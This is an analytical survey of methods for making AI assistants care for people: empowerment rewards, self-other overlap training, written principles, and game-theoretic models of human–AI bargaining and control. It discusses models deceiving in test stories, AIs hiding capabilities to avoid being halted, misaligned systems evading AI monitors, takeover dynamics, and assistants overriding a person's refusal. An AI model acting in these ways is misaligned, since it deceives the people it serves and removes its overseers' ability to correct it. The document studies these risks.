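empowerment in state s = max I(A; S | s) = max [ H(S | s) − H(S | A, s) ]

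Here A is a sequence of the person's actions, S is the state of the world after the last one, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, usually in bits. I is the mutual information between actions and outcome, which is the uncertainty about the final state minus the uncertainty that remains once the person's actions are known. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. Someone being pushed around by a crowd might end up in many places, but they have little empowerment because their own steps barely affect where they end up.

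If each action has only one possible result, a person's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states they can bring about. For example, a man on an empty five-by-five grid might be able to move one square or stay put on each of two turns. From the centre he can reach 13 squares, so his empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. From a corner he can reach 6 squares, or about 2.6 bits. If heavy blocks surround him on all four sides, he can only stay where he is, and his empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero. A robot that doesn't know where he wants to go can still raise it to 2 bits by shifting one of the blocks sideways, which lets him reach 4 squares.

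In early experiments, Du and colleagues added the person's empowerment to the assistant's ordinary reward:

reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment matters. Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train assistants on this kind of reward. In one test, a simulated person tried to walk to a goal on a grid while an assistant moved blocks out of the way. The assistant could see the person and the blocks, but not the goal. They compared this assistant with one that guessed the goal from the person's movements. These are the results when four blocks surrounded the person in the centre of the grid.

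| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.6 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Guessing the person's goal was faster when the list of possible goals was short and included the right one. When guessing failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence that its guess was wrong, so neither made progress. An assistant that increased the person's empowerment would have moved the block because it was in the way.

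Du and colleagues also tested the idea with human players in Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game about landing a spacecraft with thrusters. Empowerment took too long to calculate, so they roughly estimated it from how varied the craft's possible end positions were. The assistant learned to keep the craft stable, and players succeeded more often.

The assistant needs to know what the person can do, but not what they want. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person to get through, and two lead to the same place. A robot that ignored these facts would count doors that gave the person no new options.

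### Help that blocks the way

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, used a related measure that an assistant could estimate by observation, without a simulator of the environment. In the simplest version, the assistant's reward is the number of states that another agent, the leader, can reach within n steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the leader to seek an apple, then stopped its learning and trained the assistant to keep the leader's options open.

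In one grid, the leader could reach the apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper did this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future, but it did nothing useful when it looked less far ahead.

In another grid, the apple was at the end of a dead-end corridor and the leader needed no help. With a short horizon, the helper stood at the entrance and blocked the leader. There are few places to go from inside a dead end, so the helper scored better by keeping the leader out, even though the leader was trying to get in. A longer horizon solved the problem. Du and colleagues' method had more trouble with the same two grids. Under that method, the helper opened the door only when it looked three steps ahead, but at that setting it also blocked the corridor.

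The helpers trained by Franzmeyer and colleagues did better in larger games. In a game where two agents had to collect apples together, the helper became about as useful as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In a game of tag, helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. Franzmeyer and colleagues think this is because frequent feedback makes learning easier, and the leader's options change at every step while its reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it.

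Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, changed what the assistant tries to increase. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the influence that people's actions have given how they actually behave, not how they could behave. Opening a door that someone never uses increases their empowerment but not their effective empowerment. To estimate it, a neural network learns to predict the future both with and without knowing the person's latest action. The assistant's reward is, in essence,

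log [ P(future | state, person's action) ÷ P(future | state) ]

This quantity is large when knowing what the person just did makes the future much easier to predict. Myers and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game about cooking in a shared kitchen, with a simulated partner trained on human play. In a cramped kitchen, the partner scored 91 with an assistant that used the method, 69 with one that acted at random, and 39 with one that tried to infer the partner's reward. The advantage was smaller in two other kitchens, where the scores were 72 against about 60 and 8.4 against about 6.

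The assistant tended to follow its partner's lead. In one game it waited for the partner to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to it, although a different pot was nearly full. Finishing the fuller pot would have depended less on what the partner did.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between influence and getting what one wants. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ e) × average reward

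where β measures how reliably people choose what they value, as in the noisy-choice model, and e is about 2.718. For a given β, more effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for people's average reward. The proof assumes that people can eventually reach every state and that their possible rewards are spread evenly across those states. The second assumption is itself a guess about what people want. Even if it were true, an average over many possible goals would not protect someone whose particular goal leaves them with fewer options.

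Some goals, such as having a child, reduce a person's other options. Myers and colleagues point out that parents have fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but few people would want an assistant to prevent them from having children for that reason.

For the man with the tablets, the answer would depend on how far ahead the assistant looks. He may be able to do more over an afternoon if he skips the tablets and keeps a clear head, but more over ten years if he takes them. Whoever sets the time horizon is partly deciding how to weigh a clear head against a longer life, even though the method's main attraction is that it leaves such decisions to him.

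### From grids to programming

More recently, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. Such assistants often suggest a large block of code that starts well but relies on a wrong assumption, which the programmer has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that typing predictable lines gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write those lines and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

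They trained it on programs that people had already written. The training procedure cuts a program at a random point, and a language model estimates how likely each continuation is. The assistant then learns to produce the longest stretch of the original text for which

−log P(continuation | program so far) < η

where η is a threshold that the researchers choose. Suppose it corresponds to a probability of 50%, and the model gives the next four pieces of text probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 30%. The first three together have a probability of 81%, but adding the fourth reduces it to 24%, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

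In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. With a simulated programmer, it raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over an assistant trained by ordinary imitation.

The study is small, with eighteen people, but it shows that an assistant can be more useful when it does less. It's weaker evidence for empowerment as a goal. The training measures how predictable the text is, which Ellis and colleagues connect to the programmer's influence only through an approximate mathematical bound. A programmer could also like the assistant just because it interrupts less.

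### When helping one person disempowers another

Most of these experiments asked only whether the assistant helped the person it served. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant was not trying to help. They measure the bystander's loss as

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over the whole episode with less weight on later steps. If D is positive, the bystander had more influence alongside an assistant that acted at random.

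Yang and colleagues generated 400 five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander walked towards separate goals, and each got a new goal after reaching the last one. The table gives the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
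|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two training methods in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two are too large for that. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-guessing assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to get rid of it. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so the assistant gained less by freezing them. Whether giving an assistant more power made it more harmful therefore depended on its goal.

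Neither assistant had any reason to harm the bystander. In one grid, an assistant trained to empower the user moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goal never appeared, so the assistant left them there. The second case counts as disempowerment because the assistant is compared with a random one, which would presumably free the bystander by accident now and then. The percentages therefore combine active interference with failure to help, which most people would judge differently.

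One remedy rewards the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 grids where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The reward weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues know of no objective way to choose the weights. An assistant deciding whether to take a clinic's last appointment has the same problem of choosing weights. With many bystanders, it would also need to know what each can do.

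### Representing others as oneself

Another method borrows from research on empathy. Extreme altruists, such as people who give a kidney to a stranger, show more overlap between their brain activity when they are in distress and when others are, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in their responses to pain. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to produce a similar overlap in language models in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*.

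They wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to him. The model processes both prompts, and the researchers compare its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at a chosen layer. The quantity that training reduces is

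loss = average of (activation for self − activation for other)²

This loss contains no information about which answers are honest.

The test uses a story in which the model is in a house with Bob, a burglar. In the story, the model knows which room contains a valuable object and wants to steal it. Bob asks where the object is. Carauleanu and colleagues count the answer as deceptive if the model directs him to the room with a cheap object. They trained each of three openly available models five times and tested every version on 250 variations of the story.

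| Model | Deceptive answers before training | When asked to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The two larger models scored about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point test of general ability. All three could still usually identify where Bob believed an object was when his belief differed from theirs, so they had not simply confused him with themselves.

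The training did not always carry over to new stories. In a treasure hunt story, the larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. In a story about escaping from a locked room, Mistral's deception rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%.

Carauleanu and colleagues also trained an agent in a simple navigation game that rewarded it for leading another agent into a trap. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an agent with no incentive to deceive, although the game still rewarded deception.

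These are large reductions in deception, but reduced deception is not the same as concern. In the story, being "honest" means telling a burglar where the valuables are, and a model that cared about the owner might well lie instead. The results show that the trained model treats Bob more as it would treat itself, which helps Bob only because both want the same thing.

Bob and the model also share a goal in every training pair. The test of Bob's beliefs showed that the models could keep track of what he knew, but none of the stories tested whether they could help him get something they did not want themselves. An assistant that represented the man with the tablets as it represents itself might give him advice that would suit the assistant but not him, because it doesn't get dizzy. Overlap also extends a system's attitude towards itself to other people, so a system with no concern for its own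 welfare would have none to extend to him.

Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that later work could increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and of the user's. That would be closer to concern, but the loss measures only the distance between the two representations. Training could reduce that distance by changing the model's preferences or by making it assume that the user shares its preferences, and only the first would help the user. They also leave for future work whether the method works on a model that hides its intentions over a long period.

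### Training on written principles

Developers can also describe the behaviour they want in words. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers first write a list of principles. The model answers a set of difficult requests, criticises each answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model to produce the rewritten answers.

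Next, the model writes two answers to each request, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a given principle. Suppose the principle is to help people make their own decisions. If one answer tells the man to take his tablets and the other asks what bothers him about them, the judge would probably choose the second. Training then continues as in RLHF, except that the AI judge's choices replace some of the human annotators'. In the original version, people still judged which answers were more helpful.

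Anthropic later adapted the procedure to train character. Developers describe a trait, and the model writes user messages to which the trait is relevant. It drafts several replies to each message and ranks them by how well they express the trait. The developers then use the rankings to train a reward model.

None of this requires information about any particular user. The people who write the principles decide in advance what people in general should receive, and the model has to apply that to whoever it is talking to. If the principles require it to respect the man's wishes, it still has to work out what he wants.

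The judge sees only the text of an answer, so training rewards replies that sound concerned, whether or not concern produced them. Carauleanu and colleagues similarly argue, about honesty, that feedback-based methods have trouble distinguishing a model whose answers are accurate from one whose answers match what it internally represents as true. They hope that overlap training could complement these methods because it works on internal representations instead of answers.

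### When the guess is wrong

All four methods take something for granted about the person they are meant to help.

| Method | What it relies on | What can happen if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kindness objective | An estimate of each person's rewards, based on the system's own | It keeps working towards something the person does not want |
| Empowerment | What the person can do, and how far ahead to look | It keeps options open that the person doesn't need and closes off the one they want |
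| Self-other overlap | The other person being like the system in the ways that matter | It treats them as it would treat itself |
| Written principles | The authors' view of what people should receive, and the model's reading of each case | It may repeat the same mistake with every similar user |

Only empowerment avoids guessing what someone wants, so it is less useful when the person's goal is obvious. In Du and colleagues' grid, people took almost twice as many steps with the empowering assistant as with one that chose between two possible goals, one of them correct. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that an assistant that has guessed wrong and left someone stuck could switch to increasing that person's options.

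If developers publish a model's written principles, anyone can read them and object to mistakes, and the developers can then revise the text and train the model again. Mistakes in an estimated reward function or a set of activations are much harder to see.

The harm from a wrong guess also depends on whether the person can correct it. The block on the goal did so much damage because it stopped the person from moving, and their movements were the assistant's only evidence. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion and keep typing, and the man can ignore a reminder just as easily. But if his assistant hides a tablet in his porridge, he can't undo it once he has eaten, and he won't know to complain unless he finds out.

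## Whether reciprocity survives a large gap in power

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among people but were so much weaker, in body and mind, that they could never make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they would have no property rights. Only our "compassion and kindness" would protect them. *Hume on Resentment* explains that Hume held that people owe justice only within a society of rough equals, meaning people who are able to retaliate against one another.

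That protection can fail. Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority tempted them to imagine they stood in this position towards Native Americans, and that they threw off the restraints of both justice and humanity.

Advanced AI may make people the weaker party. Today, a programmer can reject an assistant's suggestion, and a company can withdraw a system that its customers dislike. If AI systems became far more powerful than people, those powers might last only as long as the systems allowed. Contractualists can include the powerless by appealing to a hypothetical agreement, but such an agreement gives the stronger side no incentive to keep it.

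### A bargain between people and AI

Mohseni models the human population and the AI population as two parties dividing one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. From their share, people obtain

human payoff = 1 − exp(−s × x)

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and s = 1, so their payoff, b, is about 0.63. AI makes them more productive. If s rises to 5, people can match their old payoff with a share of only 0.2. Call the share they need for this xₕ.

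The AI has a goal of its own. Its capability, κ, is how much of that goal it achieves per unit of resources when people cooperate. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of this output that it could still manage without them. At θ = 0 it can do nothing alone, perhaps because people run the power stations and make the chips, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them at all. People can cooperate only if their share is large enough to sustain their labour and institutions. The AI's payoff is

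(1 − α) × goal output + α × human payoff

where α is its degree of care, or alignment. At α = 0 the relationship is pure exchange.

Mohseni calls the relationship mutualistic if each party does better than it would without the other. For people, that means doing better than before AI. But their disagreement point, the payoff they get if negotiation fails, can be lower than what they had before, because the AI would still exist and might compete with them for land and energy. If people would lose half their former payoff to that competition, their disagreement point is about 0.32. They would be right to accept an offer worth 0.4, even though it would leave them worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

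### When exchange is enough

Take an AI with no care for people. Alone, with all the resources, it achieves κθ. If people cooperate in return for a share x, it achieves κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people gain only if x is more than xₕ. Both can gain only if

θ < 1 − xₕ

as long as xₕ is also enough to keep people working. If s = 5, exchange alone fails once θ reaches 0.8. An AI with θ = 0.9 still benefits from human work, but it would pay at most a tenth of the resources for it, and people need a fifth.

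Whether an AI benefits from reciprocity with humans does not depend on how capable it is, because an AI that is ten times as capable gains ten times as much from cooperation but also achieves ten times as much alone. The exchange ends when the AI no longer needs what humans contribute. Mohseni gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

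Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will offer only enough to keep people cooperating. If people would lose half their former payoff without a deal, and a share of 0.05 is enough to keep them working, they end up with about 0.32, even if the AI depends on them completely. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameter values. The exchange condition held in 62% of them, but people came out ahead without any care from the AI in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

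AIs that compete for human partners will bid up people's share, but never above 1 − θ. If several groups can supply the same thing, they will undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, avoids this. In one of Mohseni's examples, a controlling 5% of the population stayed ahead without any care from the AI until θ passed 0.92. The rest already needed an α of 0.81 when θ was 0.5, although this gap arose because Mohseni assumed they had less bargaining power and more to lose.

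The model can also include Hume's resentment. If people can harm the AI when bargaining fails, they can demand more than their work is worth. Suppose they can always destroy 10 units of its output. For a fully independent AI with κ = 20, that is half of what it could produce, so it would rather leave people the fifth they need. At κ = 100, 10 units is only a tenth, and the AI would rather lose that than give up a fifth. A peace that rests on threats alone isn't mutualism either, because the AI would be better off without people.

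### How much care it would take

Once θ = 1, leaving people the share they need costs the AI κxₕ of its own output and gives them b. It can come out ahead only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κxₕ. The smallest sufficient degree of care, α*, therefore satisfies

α* ≥ κxₕ ÷ (κxₕ + b)

This holds no matter how the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, it chooses its preferred share, and α* is higher. The table gives both figures for s = 5.

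| AI capability, κ | Lower bound on α* | α* if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Because α depends on the units chosen for the two payoffs, a value of 0.97 does not necessarily mean near-perfect devotion. If we measured the AI's output in tens, κ = 100 would become κ = 10, and the bound would fall from 0.97 to 0.76 without any change in the AI's behaviour. Whatever the units, α* still approaches 1 as capability grows.

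That tendency assumes insatiable goals, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, the value of an extra unit of resources to it grows without limit relative to that unit's value to people. An AI that wanted to compute as many digits of pi as possible might have such a goal, but one that wanted only the first trillion would not. When Mohseni reran the calculations with goals whose value did not grow with capability, no case required an α above 0.9. Some care was still necessary, typically an α of about 0.5 where the AI was highly independent and people were in a weak position.

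The central result is hard to dispute if we grant its premises, since an agent that gains nothing from people, fears nothing from them and doesn't care about them has no reason to give them anything. This supports Hinton's view that safety will then depend on what the AI wants. Mohseni assumes that AI will become that independent and that its goals will be insatiable, but both are open questions.

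### Care for a proxy, and the wish to stay in control

Training may produce an AI that cares about a stand-in for people's welfare, as an assistant might care about the number of tablets swallowed. In Mohseni's version, a fraction ψ of the proxy follows the human payoff, and the rest stays the same whatever people get. Such an AI bargains exactly like one that cares about people's real payoff to the degree

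αψ ÷ (1 − α + αψ)

With κ = 100, an α of 0.97 just meets the lower bound. If ψ = 0.5, the AI behaves as if its α were 0.94, which is below the bound. This case is fairly mild because half of the proxy is merely useless to people, and a proxy that improved as their welfare declined would be worse.

People may also value the ability to correct the AI, however generously it provides for them. Let c be the weight they put on control, ρ the chance that they would use full control to correct the AI, and g the value, from 0 to 1, of what the AI achieves towards its goal. Mohseni assumes that no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control. If the AI has all the bargaining power, people are then better off than before only if

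α ≥ ρg ÷ (ρg + c)

With c = 0.3 and g = 1, the requirement is 0.25 if people would correct the AI 10% of the time, but 0.75 if they would correct it 90% of the time. An AI therefore has to care more to accept more effective oversight. In the off-switch game, the robot let itself be stopped because its only goal was the person's good. Here the AI loses something by accepting correction, so it must value people's control enough to accept that loss.

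This requirement doesn't grow with an AI's capability, and it applies even if the AI's goals are easily satisfied. It is therefore harder to avoid than the need to approach perfect alignment, at least for people who would not give up all their control for comfort.

### Keeping the care in place

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, and systems that keep more resources may spread faster. If so, a system that leaves people a fifth of its resources will spread more slowly than one that leaves them nothing, unless somebody penalises the selfish one. Mohseni shows that the expected penalty must be at least as large as the share that aligned systems leave to people. In this example, if offenders lose half their resources when caught, monitors have to catch at least 40% of them.

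If the monitors are AI systems too, detection gets worse as misaligned systems spread among them. If monitors catch 80% of offenders when every monitor is aligned, misaligned systems die out when they start as less than half of the population and take over when they start as more than half. One devoted AI can't compensate for the others, because its share of the total resources shrinks as it gives them away.

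People could try to secure good terms before AI becomes independent, while they can still halt its development. But the AI's promise has to bind it later, when it will be stronger. If people don't believe the promise, they may halt a transition from which both sides could have gained. In one of Mohseni's examples, they halted it in 65% of possible later situations when α was 0, in 86% when α was 0.8 and in none once α reached 0.998. Moderate care (α = 0.8) made halting more common because it improved the existing deal, which gave people more to lose.

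People can halt an AI in time only if they also know how capable it is. But if they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even an aligned one may benefit from hiding its abilities. Mohseni finds that all highly capable AIs would hide their abilities when doing so is easy enough and such AIs are not too common. Evidence that an AI had hidden its abilities would then not indicate whether it was aligned.

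### Rights that make trade possible

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law could make cooperation between people and AI more stable. They consider the risk of war between people and AI systems with different goals. Under present law, companies own their AI systems and have every reason to switch off or reprogram one that has the wrong goals. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and people have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs.

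| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Both sides attack, so each ends up with 1,000 when it could have had 3,000.

A legal right not to be deleted might not help. Suppose people exploit the AI instead of destroying it, and let it keep part of what they would otherwise take. The AI will obey only if it keeps more than 1,000, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 can satisfy both conditions, for example if the AI gets 1,500 and people get 3,500, but a total of 3,999 cannot. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would let it keep its share, since every unit it receives is one that they lose.

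A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But a court could enforce smaller, ordinary trades that benefit both sides, such as an AI exchanging a cancer cure for computing time. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI with a steady income from trade would lose it by going to war, and fines would begin to deter it because it would have something to lose. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, adds that an AI allowed to pursue its goals openly would have less incentive to deceive people about them.

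Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could continue even after AI becomes better than people at every task, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of an AI's time is worth 1,000 units in research, and the AI needs 12 minutes for a cleaning job that takes a person an hour. The AI would give up 200 units of research by doing the job itself, so it gains by hiring the person for anything less. This works only while AI time is scarce. If running another copy costs 2 units an hour, those 12 minutes cost 0.4, and nobody will pay the person more than that. Mohseni notes that the economics writer Noah Smith defends the argument from comparative advantage but makes an exception for a world in which computing can be made from energy. In that world, it might be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

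Mohseni replies that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, so θ is below 1. What they add must also be worth more than the share they live on. Legal rights preserve trade only while trading is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules, and the gains from trading with people fall to zero as the AI becomes independent.

This reply limits Salib and Goldstein's proposal without refuting it. They restrict the proposal to moderately powerful AI, and accept that systems able to reliably overpower humanity may need nothing from people. Rights could be valuable while AI can do serious damage but still needs people, though no one knows how long that period lasts. Salib and Goldstein also compare peace with war, whereas Mohseni compares it with life before AI. A peace much better than war could still leave people poorer than they were before AI.

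### Being left alone

An AI that doesn't need people may have no reason to bother them. In the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett argues that as people lose influence, AI can harm them more easily but has less reason to. Few people have a reason to oppose hunter-gatherers today because they rarely stand in anyone's way, but many more would if hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments.

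Barnett accepts that people kill wild animals without hostility, for instance by clearing forests. He expects AI to treat people better than that because people can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities. He also thinks AIs may develop norms that protect weaker agents, since any AI could one day be weaker than its successors.

Settlers drove many hunter-gatherers off land the settlers wanted, which makes the analogy with hunter-gatherers less reassuring. The norm Barnett hopes for could also protect obsolete AIs without protecting people. Mohseni agrees with Barnett about an AI that can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, since people would then be as well off as before even without a deal. But an AI could make people poorer without violence by outbidding them for land and energy. Barnett's argument is therefore strong only if the AI's goals are modest rather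 than insatiable.

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes objects that a bargain can amount to extortion. An AI that could start a pandemic could offer not to in return for money. People would be better off paying than facing the pandemic, but another demand could follow five minutes later. As people became less able to resist, the best offer they got might eventually be a painless death. Barnett replies that AI would create so much wealth that people could still have a comfortable retirement, though he acknowledges that he has not fully defended this view. More wealth would not guarantee a comfortable retirement, however. In Mohseni's model, an AI with the stronger bargaining position can make resources five times as productive in human hands and still leave people with half their former payoff.

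### When people become cheap to keep

Growth could still help by shrinking the share of the economy people need for a comfortable life. Suppose the AI's capability rises from 1 to 100 while human productivity rises from 5 to 500. That share falls from 0.2 to 0.002. Even if the AI has all the bargaining power, α* stays at 0.35 instead of rising to 0.98.

Mohseni accepts this, but points out that an AI that doesn't care about people and has nothing to fear from them has no reason to leave them even 0.002 of its resources. This seems to be a decisive objection to relying on growth alone. Mohseni also doubts that people's needs can keep shrinking, since people require land, food and energy. This is less certain, because nobody knows how much an AI economy could produce. Growth may be most valuable when combined with imperfect care, since an AI that cared only a little about people might still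 give up 0.002 of its resources for them.

### Laws without mutual need

Among people, the weak often rely on institutions. A pensioner whose richer neighbour needs nothing from her still keeps her house because the courts would stop him from taking it. Mohseni reports that the economist Robin Hanson considers it most important to have a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own.

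Institutions can restrain an AI as long as they can impose penalties that are large compared with what it can produce. Mohseni argues that once they can't, enforcement must come from either another AI, whose own concern for people then matters, or a constraint inside the AI itself. If AI remains a tool, the same question applies to the people who control it, and α measures how much they care about everyone else.

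AIs might enforce property law to protect themselves, and worry that taking people's possessions would make their own less secure. Byrnes replies that the AIs could all gain by agreeing to exclude people from the law's protection. In Hume's example, Europeans did much the same when they kept property laws among themselves but ignored them in dealing with Native Americans. Whether AIs could make such an exception safely would depend on how easily they could distinguish AIs from people.

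Mohseni counts a constraint inside an AI as a form of alignment, but the constraint need not be care in the sense that α measures. An AI could treat people's property, or their right to refuse its help, as a limit on what it may do, without giving their welfare any weight in its goals. It would then fulfill a one-sided duty without one-sided concern, like the nurse who dislikes her patient. The model has no separate term for such a duty, so its results count against relying on exchange with a fully independent AI but don't show that care is the only alternative. A built-in limit would still have to survive competition from systems that ignored it and kept more for themselves.

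## When concern turns into paternalism

An assistant that cares about someone is more likely to interfere with them when it can't ask what they want or has little trust in their answer.

### Acting without asking

Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to crush the man's tablet into his porridge. He might be glad of it if he keeps forgetting his tablets or finds them hard to swallow. But if he has decided against taking them, the tablet would leave him dizzy all day, and he might never trust his breakfast again.

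The assistant thinks there is an 80% chance the tablet would be worth 10 to him and a 20% chance it would be worth −20. His expected gain, P, is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and his expected loss, N, is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so on average he gains 4. Preparing the tablet also sets back the assistant's other aims by 3, perhaps because it has other jobs to do.

Let w be the weight the assistant gives to his good compared with those other aims. Acting without asking is worth 4w − 3 to the assistant, and doing nothing is worth 0. If w = 0.5, acting is worth −1, so the assistant leaves him alone. If w = 1, acting is worth 1, so the assistant puts the tablet in his porridge, which harms him one time in five.

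Now suppose the assistant has a checking channel, which is any way to find out, before or after acting, whether he wants what it does. In this case it can ask him, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome, and his answer is always true. It would then act only in the 80% of cases where the tablet is good for him, so asking is worth 8w − (0.8 × 3) − 1, or 8w − 3.4.

| Weight on his good | Do nothing | Act without asking | Ask first |
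|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.6 |

Both assistants ask. An assistant with greater concern is more willing to ask, but also more willing to act without being asked. Which it does depends on whether it has a channel for asking.

The assistant's choice also depends on how much a question would burden the man, who may be asleep or tired of questions. The less caring assistant stops asking and does nothing once that burden exceeds 1.6. The more caring one keeps asking up to 4.6, but beyond that it acts without asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) also includes the burden on the person of overseeing the AI. In that model, a question that leads to no correction is a pure loss, and a correction has to be worth more than both burdens.

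The case for acting unasked depends on the 80% being right. At that chance of benefit, the man gains 4 on average from the assistant's help and nothing from the other assistant's restraint. If the true chance is 50%, he loses 5 on average, although the assistant still expects him to gain 4. The assistant could easily make this mistake if it cared about a stand-in for his welfare, such as the number of tablets he swallows. If it asked first, its bad estimate wouldn't harm him, because he would say no whenever the tablet was bad for him, and he would gain 5 on average.

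### When his answers may be wrong

People don't always know what is good for them, so suppose he answers correctly with probability q, whether the tablet would help or harm him. To keep things simple, ignore the costs of acting and asking. If the assistant defers to him, he gets only a fraction q of the possible gain, but he also suffers only a fraction 1 − q of the possible loss. Deferring is therefore worth qP − (1 − q)N, while acting whatever he says is worth P − N. Deferring is at least as good when

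q ÷ (1 − q) ≥ P ÷ N

which also follows from the general formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave for the off-switch game. Here P ÷ N is 2, so he has to be right at least two-thirds of the time.

At q = 0.6, deferring to him has an expected value of 3.2, and overriding him has an expected value of 4. He says no 44% of the time, but even after a no, the assistant estimates a 73% chance that the tablet is good for him and an expected value of 1.8 from giving it to him. The assistant would therefore defer only if ignoring his refusal itself harmed him by more than 1.8 each time, or more than 0.8 averaged over all cases, including those where he says yes.

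The weight w no longer affects the decision. Without costs, an assistant that cares a little about him overrides him in exactly the same cases as one that cares a great deal, because both compare two estimates of his own good. The decision depends instead on how confident the assistant is.

| Assistant's estimate of the chance that the tablet is good for him | How often he must be right for it to defer |
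|---|---|
| 80% | 67% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 98% |

Overriding people is sometimes clearly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. The car has reliable information about what it should do, and the toddler would be very bad at judging when to stop it. But the formula doesn't represent whether someone is an adult, so it treats an adult the same way if the assistant rates his judgment low enough.

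For a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive to wait into two parts:

incentive to wait = σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × P(correction)

Sensitivity is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to them rises. P(correction) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The second part is the expected loss if something unrelated to the action's value, such as lightning, switched the robot off with the same probability. Waiting is worthwhile only when the first part is larger.

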